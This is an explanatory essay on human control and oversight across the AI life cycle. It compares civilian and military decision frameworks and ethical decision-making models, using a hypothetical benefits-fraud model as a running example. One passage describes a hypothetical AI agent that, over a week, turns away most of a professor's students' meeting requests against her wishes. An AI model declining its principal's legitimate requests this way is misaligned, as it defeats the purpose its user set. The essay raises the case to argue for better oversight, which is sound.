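# Human control at each stage of AI development: ethical decision-making models and how well they work

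## What human control means over the life of an AI system

Human control over an AI system is people's ability to determine what the system is for, how it behaves and whether it runs. People exercise much of that control before anyone uses the system. Engineers and regulators therefore speak of the system's life cycle, which is the sequence of stages from the first idea to withdrawal. A decision point is a moment in the life cycle when a named person or body must choose whether and how to continue.

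A hypothetical city benefits office receives more applications than its staff can check for fraud. It wants a model trained on past cases to pick which applications an investigator should check. Wrongly picking an honest claimant takes up their time, worries them and may delay their payment, while missing a fraud costs the city money.

Published lists of the stages differ slightly. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* lists planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and validation, and then deployment, operation and monitoring. An Australian government standard, *AI system lifecycle*, also includes decommissioning.

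In the benefits office, managers decide during planning whether they want a model and what problem it should solve. During data and design work, the developer, who builds the system, chooses the past cases the model will learn from and decides what counts as fraud in them. In training, the developer decides which mistakes are most important for the model to avoid. Testers then decide what checks the model must pass, such as whether it may flag one group of claimants more often than another. At release, someone with authority decides whether the results are good enough to use the model on real applications. Once the system is in use, the deployer, in this case the office, decides how staff should act on the cases the model flags and when to step in. At withdrawal, someone decides when to switch the model off and what to do for the people it wrongly flagged. Projects rarely go straight through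 these stages. A failed test can send a team back to its data, and the Australian standard treats the process as iterative.

### Control and oversight

Human oversight is the part of human control that people exercise by monitoring a system in use and intervening. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and act when they see a risk. In their example, radiologists make diagnoses using a hospital tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time). The people who chose the tool's training data or decided that the hospital should buy it also exercised control, but not oversight. The distinction is not entirely strict,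 since Gaube and colleagues let overseers send a system back for retraining or redesign. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

Three common terms describe how humans are involved in an AI system. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined them in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats the definitions. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human in command, a person decides whether and when to use the system.

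Clinical trials offer examples of a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a system that screens volunteers for a trial while a researcher in the loop confirms its selections. Another system processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes those it cannot handle to a person on the loop. A trial director who drops the screening tool after a bad first month is in command. Writers use these terms loosely, though. The paper's own example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a system's safety predictions, which looks much more like a human in the loop. The European definition of "on the loop" also includes intervention during design.

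Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two modes more cleanly by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no output can then take effect, and on the loop if the output goes ahead anyway. An approval button and a veto button with a countdown may look alike on a screen, but if nobody presses the button, the first system is blocked and the second proceeds. One car can combine several arrangements. It may wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, choose a route that the driver can override, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

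More human involvement is not always better. The European guidelines acknowledge that intervention in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest mode, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A person's position in the process therefore doesn't show how much that person controls.

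### Meaningful human control

A bare promise of human control over a weapon excludes very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of its mission. Campaigners against autonomous weapons ran into this difficulty early. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the minister's own department had called it a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and argued that this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, pointed out the conflict.

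The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

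According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), "meaningful human control" was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 but still has no universally accepted definition. This is partly because people dropped the second half of the phrase, which specified what humans were to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the shortened phrase could refer to a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack.

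Philosophers took up the phrase "meaningful human control" because they worried about blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of the 2018 crash in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg. The designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed such cars on public roads and Uber all had a part in it. People who see a responsibility gap in this case doubt that any one of them had enough knowledge and control to bear the blame.

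*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known attempt to close the gap. It starts from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help does not meet the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "the process" to include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

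The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not to humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well. The classifier had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud model could fail in the same way if the office's investigators had spent years concentrating on one district and the model had learned only the addresses.

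Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A driver using assisted cruise control does not meet the first requirement if they believe the car can detect cyclists when it cannot, or the second if they know the car's limits but assume the manufacturer is responsible for everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have to find out what drivers are able and motivated to do in practice, and that drivers may need new training and licences.

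The requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding excludes cases where they are split between people. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Although everyone means well and the programmers have the necessary knowledge, nobody meets the requirement, which leaves a responsibility gap.

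On this account, a person can control a system and still use it wrongly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions for control and is guilty. Article 36 wanted a human action at the start of every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system through decisions they made much earlier. They doubt that present military procedures achieve this, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and its ability to comply with the law where it is used.

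### When reasons do not settle the choice

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons, once found and weighed, favour one course of action. Kozlovski argues that they often do not. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the matter, and for most people it would not. More information or computing power would not settle the choice.

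Kozlovski tests this against several proposals for making tracking workable. Veluwenkamp proposes that systems follow only normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action, and ignore whatever merely motivates a user. But the reasons for choosing law and for choosing the clarinet are all good ones, and they still leave the choice open. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would draw an explicit moral boundary around the situations a system may handle, which leaves open choices inside the boundary. A third proposal, from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, ranks reasons by their distance from the action, so that a passenger's momentary wish to steer gives way to her longer-term aim of getting home safely. Such a ranking seems to need a value for each reason, and where reasons share no unit of measurement, somebody has to invent one. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose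 soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages. A program could score negotiation and punishment precisely, but the scores wouldn't make either one the right answer.

Tracing is weakened too, because a person who answers for a recommendation normally needs to know the reasons behind it. If a system recommends patient A over patient B for an organ and cites A's age, the doctor has a reason for choosing A but cannot explain why B was passed over, since there were also good reasons to choose B. Kozlovski allows that such an explanation may be enough for assigning blame, which mainly requires ruling out bad reasons. But to justify the choice or regard it as her own, the doctor would have to know what trade-off the designers built in.

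Designers could make a system withhold its recommendation in such cases, though it might then be of little use if the cases are common. They could also build in a rule for breaking the deadlock and disclose it. Kozlovski leaves the solution open and admits that researchers still need real cases to show how widespread the problem is, but his examples are persuasive. The benefits office clearly faces this problem. It must decide how many honest claimants it may trouble to catch one more false claim, and facts about fraud can't settle that number. Both conditions can probably still be met if a named person makes the choice openly and answers for it, rather than leaving it to an engineer who picks a threshold for convenience.

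### Why attention moved to earlier stages

A threshold set before release determines which later applications are flagged, and an investigator who looks only at flagged files will never see the rest. Earlier choices matter even more when a system acts faster than people can react. A car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to approve, but Baum and Laux point out that a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Similarly, under the European guidelines, as summarized in cep's policy brief *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, people must test a system more extensively the less they can oversee it.

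Volume has the same effect as speed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a professor whose AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, handles dozens of messages an hour. If she has to approve each reply, she might as well write them all herself, but reviewing only totals means she learns of problems late. Over a week the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason. Because students tend to ask at short notice, most of the people it turns away are her own students, a pattern she would reject.

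Their remedy is for the professor to write down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may not do, which commitments should guide it and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. She still does some monitoring while the agent works, since the conditions for handing back determine when she steps in, but most of her influence shifts to before and after it acts. This is a philosophical argument built on an invented case, and it does not show how well real users would write such instructions. It is harder to dispute that a person who cannot look at each action has to shape the actions some other way.

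Written rules have been slower to address the early stages of an AI system's life. MIT's *AI lifecycle stages* describes an analysis in which a language model sorted AI governance documents by the life-cycle stages they covered. The documents mentioned risks most often at deployment and during operation and monitoring, and less often during data collection and processing. A benefits office that followed such rules could choose its old case files as training data, including the habits of past investigators recorded in them, before anyone had to justify the choice.

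## Frameworks that assign decisions to stages

Several groups have published frameworks that assign decisions about an AI system to stages of its life cycle. The frameworks differ in length, purpose and vocabulary, so a single template makes them easier to compare. A complete entry for one decision point has six parts: the stage, the question, the person or body who answers it, the evidence they need, the rule for proceeding and the record they keep.

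One entry for the benefits office might cover the end of testing, when the head of benefits decides whether the fraud model is good enough to use on real applications. The head bases the decision on a trial in which investigators checked a sample of both flagged and unflagged applications. The office may proceed only if at least three in ten flagged applications were fraudulent and the model flagged honest claimants about equally often in every district. The head then signs a note giving the figures, the reasons for the decision and any objections from staff.

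An entry with a missing part still looks like a safeguard but works less well. If it names nobody, each manager can assume that another has approved the model. If it has no rule, a poor trial result is open to negotiation with people who have already spent the budget. If nobody keeps a record, a claimant who complains two years later cannot find out what the office knew. A decision point with a stated rule is a gate, because a project may pass it only by meeting the conditions.

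### Civilian frameworks

The 3D model, created by two philosophers in 2025, is named after its three stages: design, development and deployment. Each stage has two main questions. During design, a team asks what it is building and whether to build it. During development, it asks how to build the system and why to build it that way. At deployment, it asks where people can ethically use the system and whom that use will affect.

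More specific questions follow from these. A design team asks who would benefit, who would be harmed if something went wrong, and whether some people would gain at the expense of others. In the benefits office, the city would keep the money it saved, while mistaken checks would burden honest claimants. Developers ask how to collect training data without introducing bias, so the office would ask whether its investigators' past decisions are a reliable guide to fraud. At deployment, the team compares the setting its data came from with the one where it wants to use the system. A model trained on applications from the city centre might do badly in the suburbs.

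The designers apply their questions to Microsoft's Recall, a feature built to help people find things they had previously seen on a Windows computer. Recall took screenshots every few seconds, extracted their contents and stored them in an unencrypted database. Security researchers then showed that an intruder could access this database, which might include passwords and financial details. In the designers' reconstruction, the design questions would have led the team to weigh convenience against privacy. Their sample answers end with a recommendation to stop unless the company can ensure robust security. Developers who received that recommendation would probably have encrypted the data, and questions about misuse at deployment would have brought up identity theft and blackmail. The case shows clearly how the questions work, but because the designers already knew what had gone wrong, it is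 not evidence that a team at Microsoft would have given the same answers beforehand.

The model covers the questions and the record most fully. A team can write its answers in a table, with a recommendation at the bottom, and hand the table to whoever works on the next stage. Managers who ignore the recommendation cannot claim that nobody had thought of the problem, and a junior designer who raised it is harder to scapegoat. The record may also make it easier to abandon a bad project. People tend to continue failing projects because they have already invested in them, and a written condition from an earlier stage gives them a reason to stop.

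The model gives less detail about who answers its questions, what evidence they need and what rule they follow. The development team answers the questions. Its members should investigate what they do not know instead of guessing, and may have to consult other people. The designers think it would be better if a diverse group at some distance from the project also reviewed the decisions, but they do not require this. The team may continue if it judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The designers deliberately left this judgement open because they want developers to make up their own minds about the values involved. As a result, a team could answer every question conscientiously and still build a harmful system. The designers had not tested the model when they published it, so its benefits were still predictions.

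The designers chose three stages because developers can easily remember them and because finer divisions tend to overlap in practice. This leaves testing and withdrawal without stages of their own. The designers partly make up for this by telling teams to consider later stages and revisit earlier ones. For example, a team thinks about deployment during design, and at deployment it returns to the purpose it set earlier. The designers expect each question to come up at least twice before people start using the system and at least once afterwards.

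*capAI*, a procedure that Oxford researchers released in March 2022, has five stages: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It is meant to help organisations check their systems against the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft. The draft sorted systems by risk. It banned some uses, such as social scoring, placed strict requirements on systems in high-risk areas such as recruitment and law enforcement, and put few or no requirements on most others. Stand-alone high-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the legal requirements. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the requirements would become part of those products' existing tests.

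An organisation that uses *capAI* works through an internal review protocol stage by stage. The protocol covers whether the organisation is aware of possible failures, how well it performs and whether it has the resources to prevent, respond to and correct failures. It also requires the organisation to state explicitly any trade-offs it has to make between values. The organisation then produces a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. It can also produce a scorecard covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and other outsiders.

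These records have different readers. Access to the protocol is restricted, although the organisation may have to disclose it, like its accounts, in a contract or a court case. Suppose the benefits office followed this procedure and the model delayed an honest claimant's payment. The claimant could learn from the scorecard what the model was for and what kind of data it used. The office's reasoning about how many honest people it was willing to inconvenience would probably be in the protocol, which the claimant could not see without legal action.

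The Act gives *capAI* a rule from outside the development team, which the 3D model lacks. A provider cannot lawfully decide that the benefits of a prohibited system outweigh its harms. However, the Act changed before the EU adopted it in 2024, so an organisation has to check the 2022 version of *capAI* against the final law. The law also sets only a minimum, which leaves some choices open. It may require the benefits office to manage the risk of wrongly flagging people without specifying how many wrong flags are acceptable.

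### Military frameworks

Article 36's demand for human control over individual attacks placed the human decision close to the moment when a weapon is used. In 2018 the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons took a wider view and listed "human-machine touchpoints", the points in a weapon's life at which people can exercise control. There are six:

- political direction before development
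- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, and command and control
- use and abort, meaning the attack and the power to call it off
- assessment after use

The touchpoints supply little beyond the first part of the template, the stage. The list doesn't specify which official must decide, what evidence the decision requires, or what condition must be met before work continues. Governments that disagreed about how much control was necessary could therefore accept the same list.

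By 2026 the group's working draft contained specific measures for human judgement and control. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) interprets them as a guard against nominal control, in which people appear to carry out legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. In her example, an AI system helps to select targets. Operators make the final decision, but they may rely on the system so heavily that they miss its mistakes.

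IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) divides the life of a military system more finely, into nine stages. IEEE is an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. Its research group on autonomy and AI in defence wanted the framework to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements, guide ethical discussion and determine who is responsible. The framework is a white paper, and IEEE lists no standard by the group, either in force or in preparation. A defence ministry can therefore adopt the framework, but inspectors have no standard from the group to use when certifying a weapon.

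The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) uses these nine stages to organise practical advice. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark consulted 49 specialists from technical, military, legal and political fields through surveys, interviews and workshops. They turned to practitioners partly because governments still disagreed about the need for new binding rules and seemed unlikely to agree on detailed ones soon. The resulting toolkit lists the people each stage mainly concerns and what they should do. The examples below come from the toolkit, which combines the stages of command and tactical use.

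| Stage in the IEEE framework | People mainly concerned | Example of a decision or task |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Political and strategic decision-makers | Decide which uses to rule out and how much risk to accept |
| Research and development | Designers, researchers and developers | Record the limits of the training data and make sure others read the record |
| Procurement and acquisition | Procurement officials | Check that a vendor's product fits the purpose set earlier |
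| Testing and evaluation | Engineers, with legal and ethical advisers | Find out whether users understand the system, and consider not deploying it |
| Education, training and human-system integration | Officials who design and run training | Teach operators to cross-check outputs and recognise failures |
| Political and strategic considerations | Political leaders and military officials | Judge whether using the system could escalate a conflict |
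| Operational command and tactical use | Commanders and operators | Keep to the planned circumstances, and slow, override or switch off the system if necessary |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Commanders with experience of earlier deployments | Decide whether to continue, pause, update or retire the system |

Some advice applies to almost every stage in the table. Before development, political leaders decide how much risk they will accept and how much human intervention each level of risk requires. Developers then build ways to intervene, such as a means of overriding the system. Procurement officials check that a purchased system has these controls, and testers try them in realistic conditions. Commanders use them in operations, and reviewers compare what happened with the original risk assessment. If the leaders never decide how much risk is acceptable, everyone after them has to guess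 what kind of intervention is enough.

The toolkit also divides human agency into three abilities: understanding a system well enough to foresee its effects, deciding in time what to do, and acting in a way that changes how the system is used. Each practice supports one or more of these. The distinction is useful because a safeguard can provide one ability without the others. For example, an operator with an off switch can act, but may not understand the system well enough to know when to use it.

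The last row of the table raises a difficulty because commanders who used a system know most about how it behaved but may also have reasons to defend their decision to use it. The toolkit partly addresses this by recommending a review panel that includes legal, political and technical experts.

Other defence writers divide the life cycle in much the same way. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) describes nine stages of control over weapons, beginning with a legal and policy framework. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists stages almost identical to those of the IEEE framework in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*. Shanahan mainly wants the United States to stay ahead of China and Russia, and recommends putting systems into use early to learn from them. The toolkit is mainly meant to strengthen human agency. Since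 the same stages serve both purposes, they do not determine how cautious an organisation will be.

### The rule for going on

The next table compares the main frameworks with the template. For the military stages, it uses the toolkit's advice, which goes beyond the stages.

| Part | 3D model | *capAI* | UN touchpoints | The AutoPractices Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Three | Five | Six | Nine |
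| Question | Two main questions per stage | Does the system meet the law and the organisation's own values? | Blank | Mostly tasks instead of questions |
| Who answers | The development team | The organisation that provides or uses the system | Blank | A group of people for each stage |
| Evidence | The team's answers and any investigation they need | The organisation's awareness, performance and resources | Blank | Tests, audits and feedback from users |
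| Rule for going on | The team's judgement of benefits and costs | Legal requirements for high-risk systems | Blank | Risk thresholds that each organisation sets |
| Record | A table of answers and a recommendation | Protocol, datasheet and optional scorecard | Blank | Documents at every stage and logs during use |

Apart from the legal requirements, none of these frameworks gives a rule that would stop a particular project. This is reasonable, because no single error rate could suit a fraud model, a medical device and a missile, and, as Kozlovski argues, the relevant reasons sometimes leave a choice open. But a framework can require people to set their own rule. The benefits office could write down its minimum of three frauds in ten flags before the trial begins. If it waited for the results, it could pick a number the model had already reached.

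American policy on autonomous weapons is a practical example of a gate. According to Shanahan, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Shanahan suggests that the reviewers also define the conditions in which each system may operate, anticipate foreseeable outcomes and impose technical and procedural limits. He also wants the department to assess how ready people are to work with a system, as well as how ready the technology is.

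He also proposes that armed forces never use an advanced AI system in combat before trying it in training, exercises and wargames. This rule is unusually easy to check, and a commander can't satisfy it by giving thoughtful answers to a questionnaire. But as he words it, a system could perform badly in an exercise and still meet the condition, so a useful gate needs to require a particular result as well as a test.

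Precise rules can also fail, because people may work towards the rule and lose sight of its purpose. The AutoPractices Project recommends exact measures for testing, but warns against working through a checklist of legal and ethical items merely to get a system delivered. It also calls for testing in a range of situations, including ones the designers did not plan for, and for testers to be free to recommend against deployment. For the benefits office, this would mean checking the model on unusual cases, such as claimants who have just moved to the city, even if it had already met the target for the average claimant.

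### Answering for early decisions

In *Establishing Human Responsibility and Accountability at Early Stages of the Lifecycle* (2025), Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode argued that people have the most control over a defence system early in its life. They concluded that those who make the early decisions should be answerable for them. Both later worked on the AutoPractices toolkit, which explains how early choices narrow later ones.

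In a hypothetical case, political leaders approve a tool that recognises military vehicles but do not limit where the army may use it. The developers train it on images from one region, and procurement officials accept the vendor's test results. An operator in another region then sees one recommended target and has a few seconds to respond. The operator can reject the recommendation, but cannot easily know that the training images did not include this landscape or these vehicles. A limit on where the tool could be used, a note about its training data or an independent test would each have given the operator a better choice.

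For the same reason, commanders may overestimate how much agency earlier decisions have left them, as the AutoPractices Project warns. One participant said that if people do not exercise agency earlier, "at the use stage, it might be too late". The toolkit has eleven practices for the period before development, more than for any other stage. Some participants thought the project's definition of agency was mainly about use, yet most of their responses concerned the early stages. This is evidence of what experienced people consider important, but it does not measure how much later harm an early decision prevents.

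Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, a toolkit that examines twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns at different stages. They argue that people have to build in human agency from before development through to review after use, and cannot rely only on the last steps before an attack. One technical concern is that a model trained on data from a single region may fail elsewhere. An ethical concern is that soldiers who use a system routinely will lose the skill to judge for themselves. A legal concern is that good technical performance does not prove that a weapon complies with the law of war, and a strategic concern is that using AI may make it easier for governments to resort to force.

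It is harder to say what early decision-makers should answer for. They have the most options but the least evidence, since nobody has yet built or tested the system. The manager who first approves a fraud model cannot know how it will behave three years later, after the law on benefits has changed, but can foresee that past case files will reflect investigators' habits and can require someone to check for them. It seems fair to hold early decision-makers responsible for foreseeable risks and for arranging later checks, and to excuse them for problems that a reasonable check would have missed. This fits the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which ties responsibility to what a person understands. Similarly, under the 3D model, a thorough record should protect a team from blame for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

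Holding early decision-makers responsible should not release later ones from responsibility. Shanahan writes that commanders will answer for how they use autonomous systems once the systems are approved. Under Conn and Bode's argument, the senior officials who approved the systems would also answer for their part. Holding both groups responsible would give officials more reason to refuse a weak system and commanders more reason to question using an approved system in unsuitable conditions.

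This division is harder to apply when the buyer acquires a finished product. Many armed forces buy AI systems that a company has already designed, and the AutoPractices Project acknowledges that involving users in the early stages may then be difficult. The people who chose the data and the interface work for the vendor, outside the chain of command. The buyer can still run its own tests, ask for documents about the data and refuse the product, and the toolkit advises buyers not to rely on the vendor's claims. A benefits office that bought a fraud model would be in the same position. Its early decision would be whether to buy the model, and it would have to find out what choices the vendor had made before it signed the contract.

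### A sequence of stages or a recurring process

All these frameworks use the term "life cycle", but specialists disagree about what it means. Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, who come from law, engineering, political theory and international relations, discovered this disagreement among themselves while preparing an event at the UN (*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, 2026). To engineers, the life cycle is a linear sequence in which a system moves from planning to design, development, deployment, operation and withdrawal. Work may repeat within a stage, but the system as a whole moves forward. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often mean a recurring social process in which technology, institutions, laws, professional habits and political incentives keep influencing one another.

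The difference affects where people look for problems. Suppose the benefits office retrains its fraud model every year on the cases its investigators have confirmed. The investigators look only at applications the model flagged, so they find fraud only where the model already predicted it, and each retraining strengthens that pattern. The data team used accurate records, the testers found that most flags were correct, and the investigators followed their instructions. Reviewers who checked each stage separately might find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the stages affect one another.

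On the linear reading, an organisation must attach each safeguard to a stage. It decides when to run a safety test, when lawyers should review the system and what engineers must show before deployment. On the recurring reading, people who would otherwise work separately must stay in contact. Dorsey and colleagues want operators to take part in planning, developers to stay involved after deployment, and lawyers and ethicists to be involved throughout. They also want incident reports, a new assessment after any significant modification, and regular checks on how a system changes people's decisions. The organisation should then apply what it learns from using the system to its next design, test and purchase.

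Much of this depends on documents. The group recommends recording intended uses, assumptions, test methods, known limits, human reviews and lessons from operations, so that someone investigating an incident can trace a decision to its origin. In her notes for the UN, Bode, one of the four, proposes that people who use a system be able to check its outputs against other sources, challenge them and report back to those who built it. She also proposes that users keep consistent records to pass knowledge and concerns up and down the chain of command. She adds that feedback works only if the organisation is willing to listen.

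Dorsey and colleagues would keep the engineers' sequence, which they accept already includes controls throughout a system's life. They place their own first questions, including whether anyone should use the system at all, in the planning stage. But they think the usual controls don't adequately address human agency or moral and legal responsibility. They also fear that a list of stages without real oversight will make an organisation appear responsible while doing little to prevent harmful uses.

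One argument for linear stages is that some things have to happen in order. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and approval after release cannot prevent the first mistake. The IEEE framework, as quoted by the AutoPractices Project, takes a middle position, calling some stages "necessarily sequential" while allowing that many overlap. It also describes activities that continue throughout, including risk assessment, monitoring and the handover of responsibility and knowledge. Political and strategic considerations are sixth in its list, but governments have to think about strategy long before anyone trains an operator, so that position makes sense only if the list is not chronological.

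Stages also give people a definite point at which they can refuse. In a process with no fixed decision points, people can put off an objection from one meeting to the next while the project continues. Similarly, if responsibility arises from the relationships between engineers, commanders, lawyers, buyers and politicians, each of them can plausibly blame the others after an accident. An organisation that wants someone to answer for such accidents still has to name a person and a date, even though the recurring reading describes well how the accidents happen.

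The two readings can be combined if each approval states when it expires. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends deciding before development how long people may use a system without a review or retest, and calls for new tests after updates. In the benefits office, the head's approval might lapse after a year, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or the share of correct flags drops below three in ten. The office would then return to testing and decide again, keeping its sequence of stages but repeating part of it.

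Expiry conditions catch only the changes that somebody thought to look for. In the example of the model that learns from its own flags, the share of correct flags could stay high for years while the office missed more and more fraud elsewhere. Investigators would notice this only if they kept checking a random sample of unflagged applications, a measure people are more likely to think of if they study how the stages affect one another. Systems that keep learning during use are an even harder case. One participant in the AutoPractices work spoke of "tiny AI lifecycles" that occur while people use a system. If a model changes every day, the version that passed the test is no longer the one in operation, so a yearly approval means little. The toolkit recommends closer monitoring of such systems and reviews before and after deployment, but it does not specify how much a system may change before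 people must stop it and test it again.

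## How developers and managers reach ethical decisions

A framework can specify who decides at each stage, but that person still has to recognise the problem, settle on an answer and act on it. An ethical decision-making model describes the steps by which a person or organisation reaches an ethical choice. Prescriptive models, such as the 3D model, set out how people ought to choose. Descriptive models are meant to explain how people choose in practice, including how they go wrong. Two descriptive models from 1986 still shape research on the people who build AI.

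### Rest's four components

The American psychologist James Rest divided ethical behaviour into four components. A person has to notice that a situation raises an ethical issue, judge which action is right, intend to take that action, and carry it out. Rest treated these as separate abilities, so someone can be good at one and poor at another.

In a hypothetical case, four developers each build a fraud model for a benefits office from old case files, most of which come from one heavily investigated district. The first never notices the imbalance. The second notices it but judges that the office is entitled to use its own records. The third thinks the data is unfair but cares more about finishing on time. The fourth intends to object but gives up when a manager gets annoyed. All four deliver the same model, so nobody could tell from the software what had gone wrong. But the remedies differ.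 Training in spotting biased data might help the developer who missed the problem, but it would not help the one who backed down.

Researchers now also use Rest's components to study decisions that involve AI. In *Evaluating Ethical Perceptions in Human and Hybrid Decision-Making Across Organizational Cultures*, Kazemkhani applies them to how people perceive the ethics of purely human decisions and of decisions that combine human and AI processes.

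### The Hunt–Vitell model

The marketing scholars Shelby Hunt and Scott Vitell described the process in more detail in *A General Theory of Marketing Ethics*. They observed that almost all theoretical work in their field offered guidelines for good behaviour, and they wanted to explain how people actually decide. Other researchers later applied their model well beyond marketing. *Understanding Ethical Diversity in Organizations* (Hunt and Hansen, 2007) set out a revised version.

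The process begins when someone perceives an ethical problem. If they see only a technical problem, none of the later steps happens. Someone who does see the ethical problem then thinks of possible actions, usually fewer than are available. Two people may behave differently simply because they thought of different options.

The person evaluates each option in two ways. A deontological evaluation compares the action itself with the person's rules, such as a rule against deceiving customers. A teleological evaluation considers the consequences for each group of people, how likely they are, how good or bad they would be, and how much the group matters. Most people's ethical judgements draw on both evaluations, but the model has no formula for combining them because Hunt and Vitell expect different people to do so differently.

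People usually intend to do what they judge to be most ethical, but consequences also affect their intentions directly. Someone can believe that one option is the most ethical and still intend to choose another because it benefits them or a person they care about. They will probably feel guilty, unlike a colleague who does the same thing in good conscience. Circumstances can also prevent people from doing what they intend. Afterwards, people learn from the results, and tend to repeat what their organisation rewards and avoid what it punishes, whether or not it was ethical.

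Personal characteristics such as religion, values and strength of character influence the whole process, as do the norms of a person's culture, industry, profession and organisation. Most of these norms are informal, and people learn them by watching how colleagues solve problems. Hunt and Hansen report that market researchers became more alert to ethical issues as they absorbed the norms of their profession, whereas those with formal ethics training were less alert. They suggest that the courses may have strengthened the belief that right and wrong are relative. The correlation doesn't prove that the courses did harm, but it gives companies good reason to check what their ethics training achieves.

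According to Hunt and Hansen, tests have uniformly supported the model. Hunt helped develop it, though, and a model with so many influences and no formula is hard to contradict. The model is probably most useful as a list of places where a decision can go wrong.

### One developer's choice

In *Applying the Hunt Vitell ethics model to artificial intelligence ethics*, Ferrell and Ferrell (2021) asked how programmers could supply the ethical part of decisions that AI was taking over from people, and offered a revised Hunt–Vitell model as a blueprint. Ferrell, Harrison and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *A theoretical framework to guide AI ethical decision making*. They argue that principles and rules should be the foundation of an ethical company culture, in which everyone involved knows about AI ethics and helps to develop it. Their version of the model takes account of cultural,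 industry, organisational and legal standards.

Most of this was already in the Hunt–Vitell model, but that model treats the legal system as part of culture, while the adaptation treats law separately. That makes sense for AI, since a law such as the EU's AI Act can rule out an option before a developer considers it. The four standards leave out professional standards, which Hunt and Vitell list separately. AI developers need no licence to practise, so professional norms may influence them less than they influence doctors, but the omission is still a loss if such norms make people notice ethical problems.

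Suppose a developer working on the fraud model discovers that most of the confirmed frauds come from the heavily investigated district. If she treated this as an ordinary data problem, she might fix it only if it lowered the model's accuracy score. But she realises it could be unfair to people who live there. She thinks of two options: train the model on the old files, or ask the office to investigate a random sample of applications and wait two months for the results. It doesn't occur to her that the office could launch the model in other districts first.

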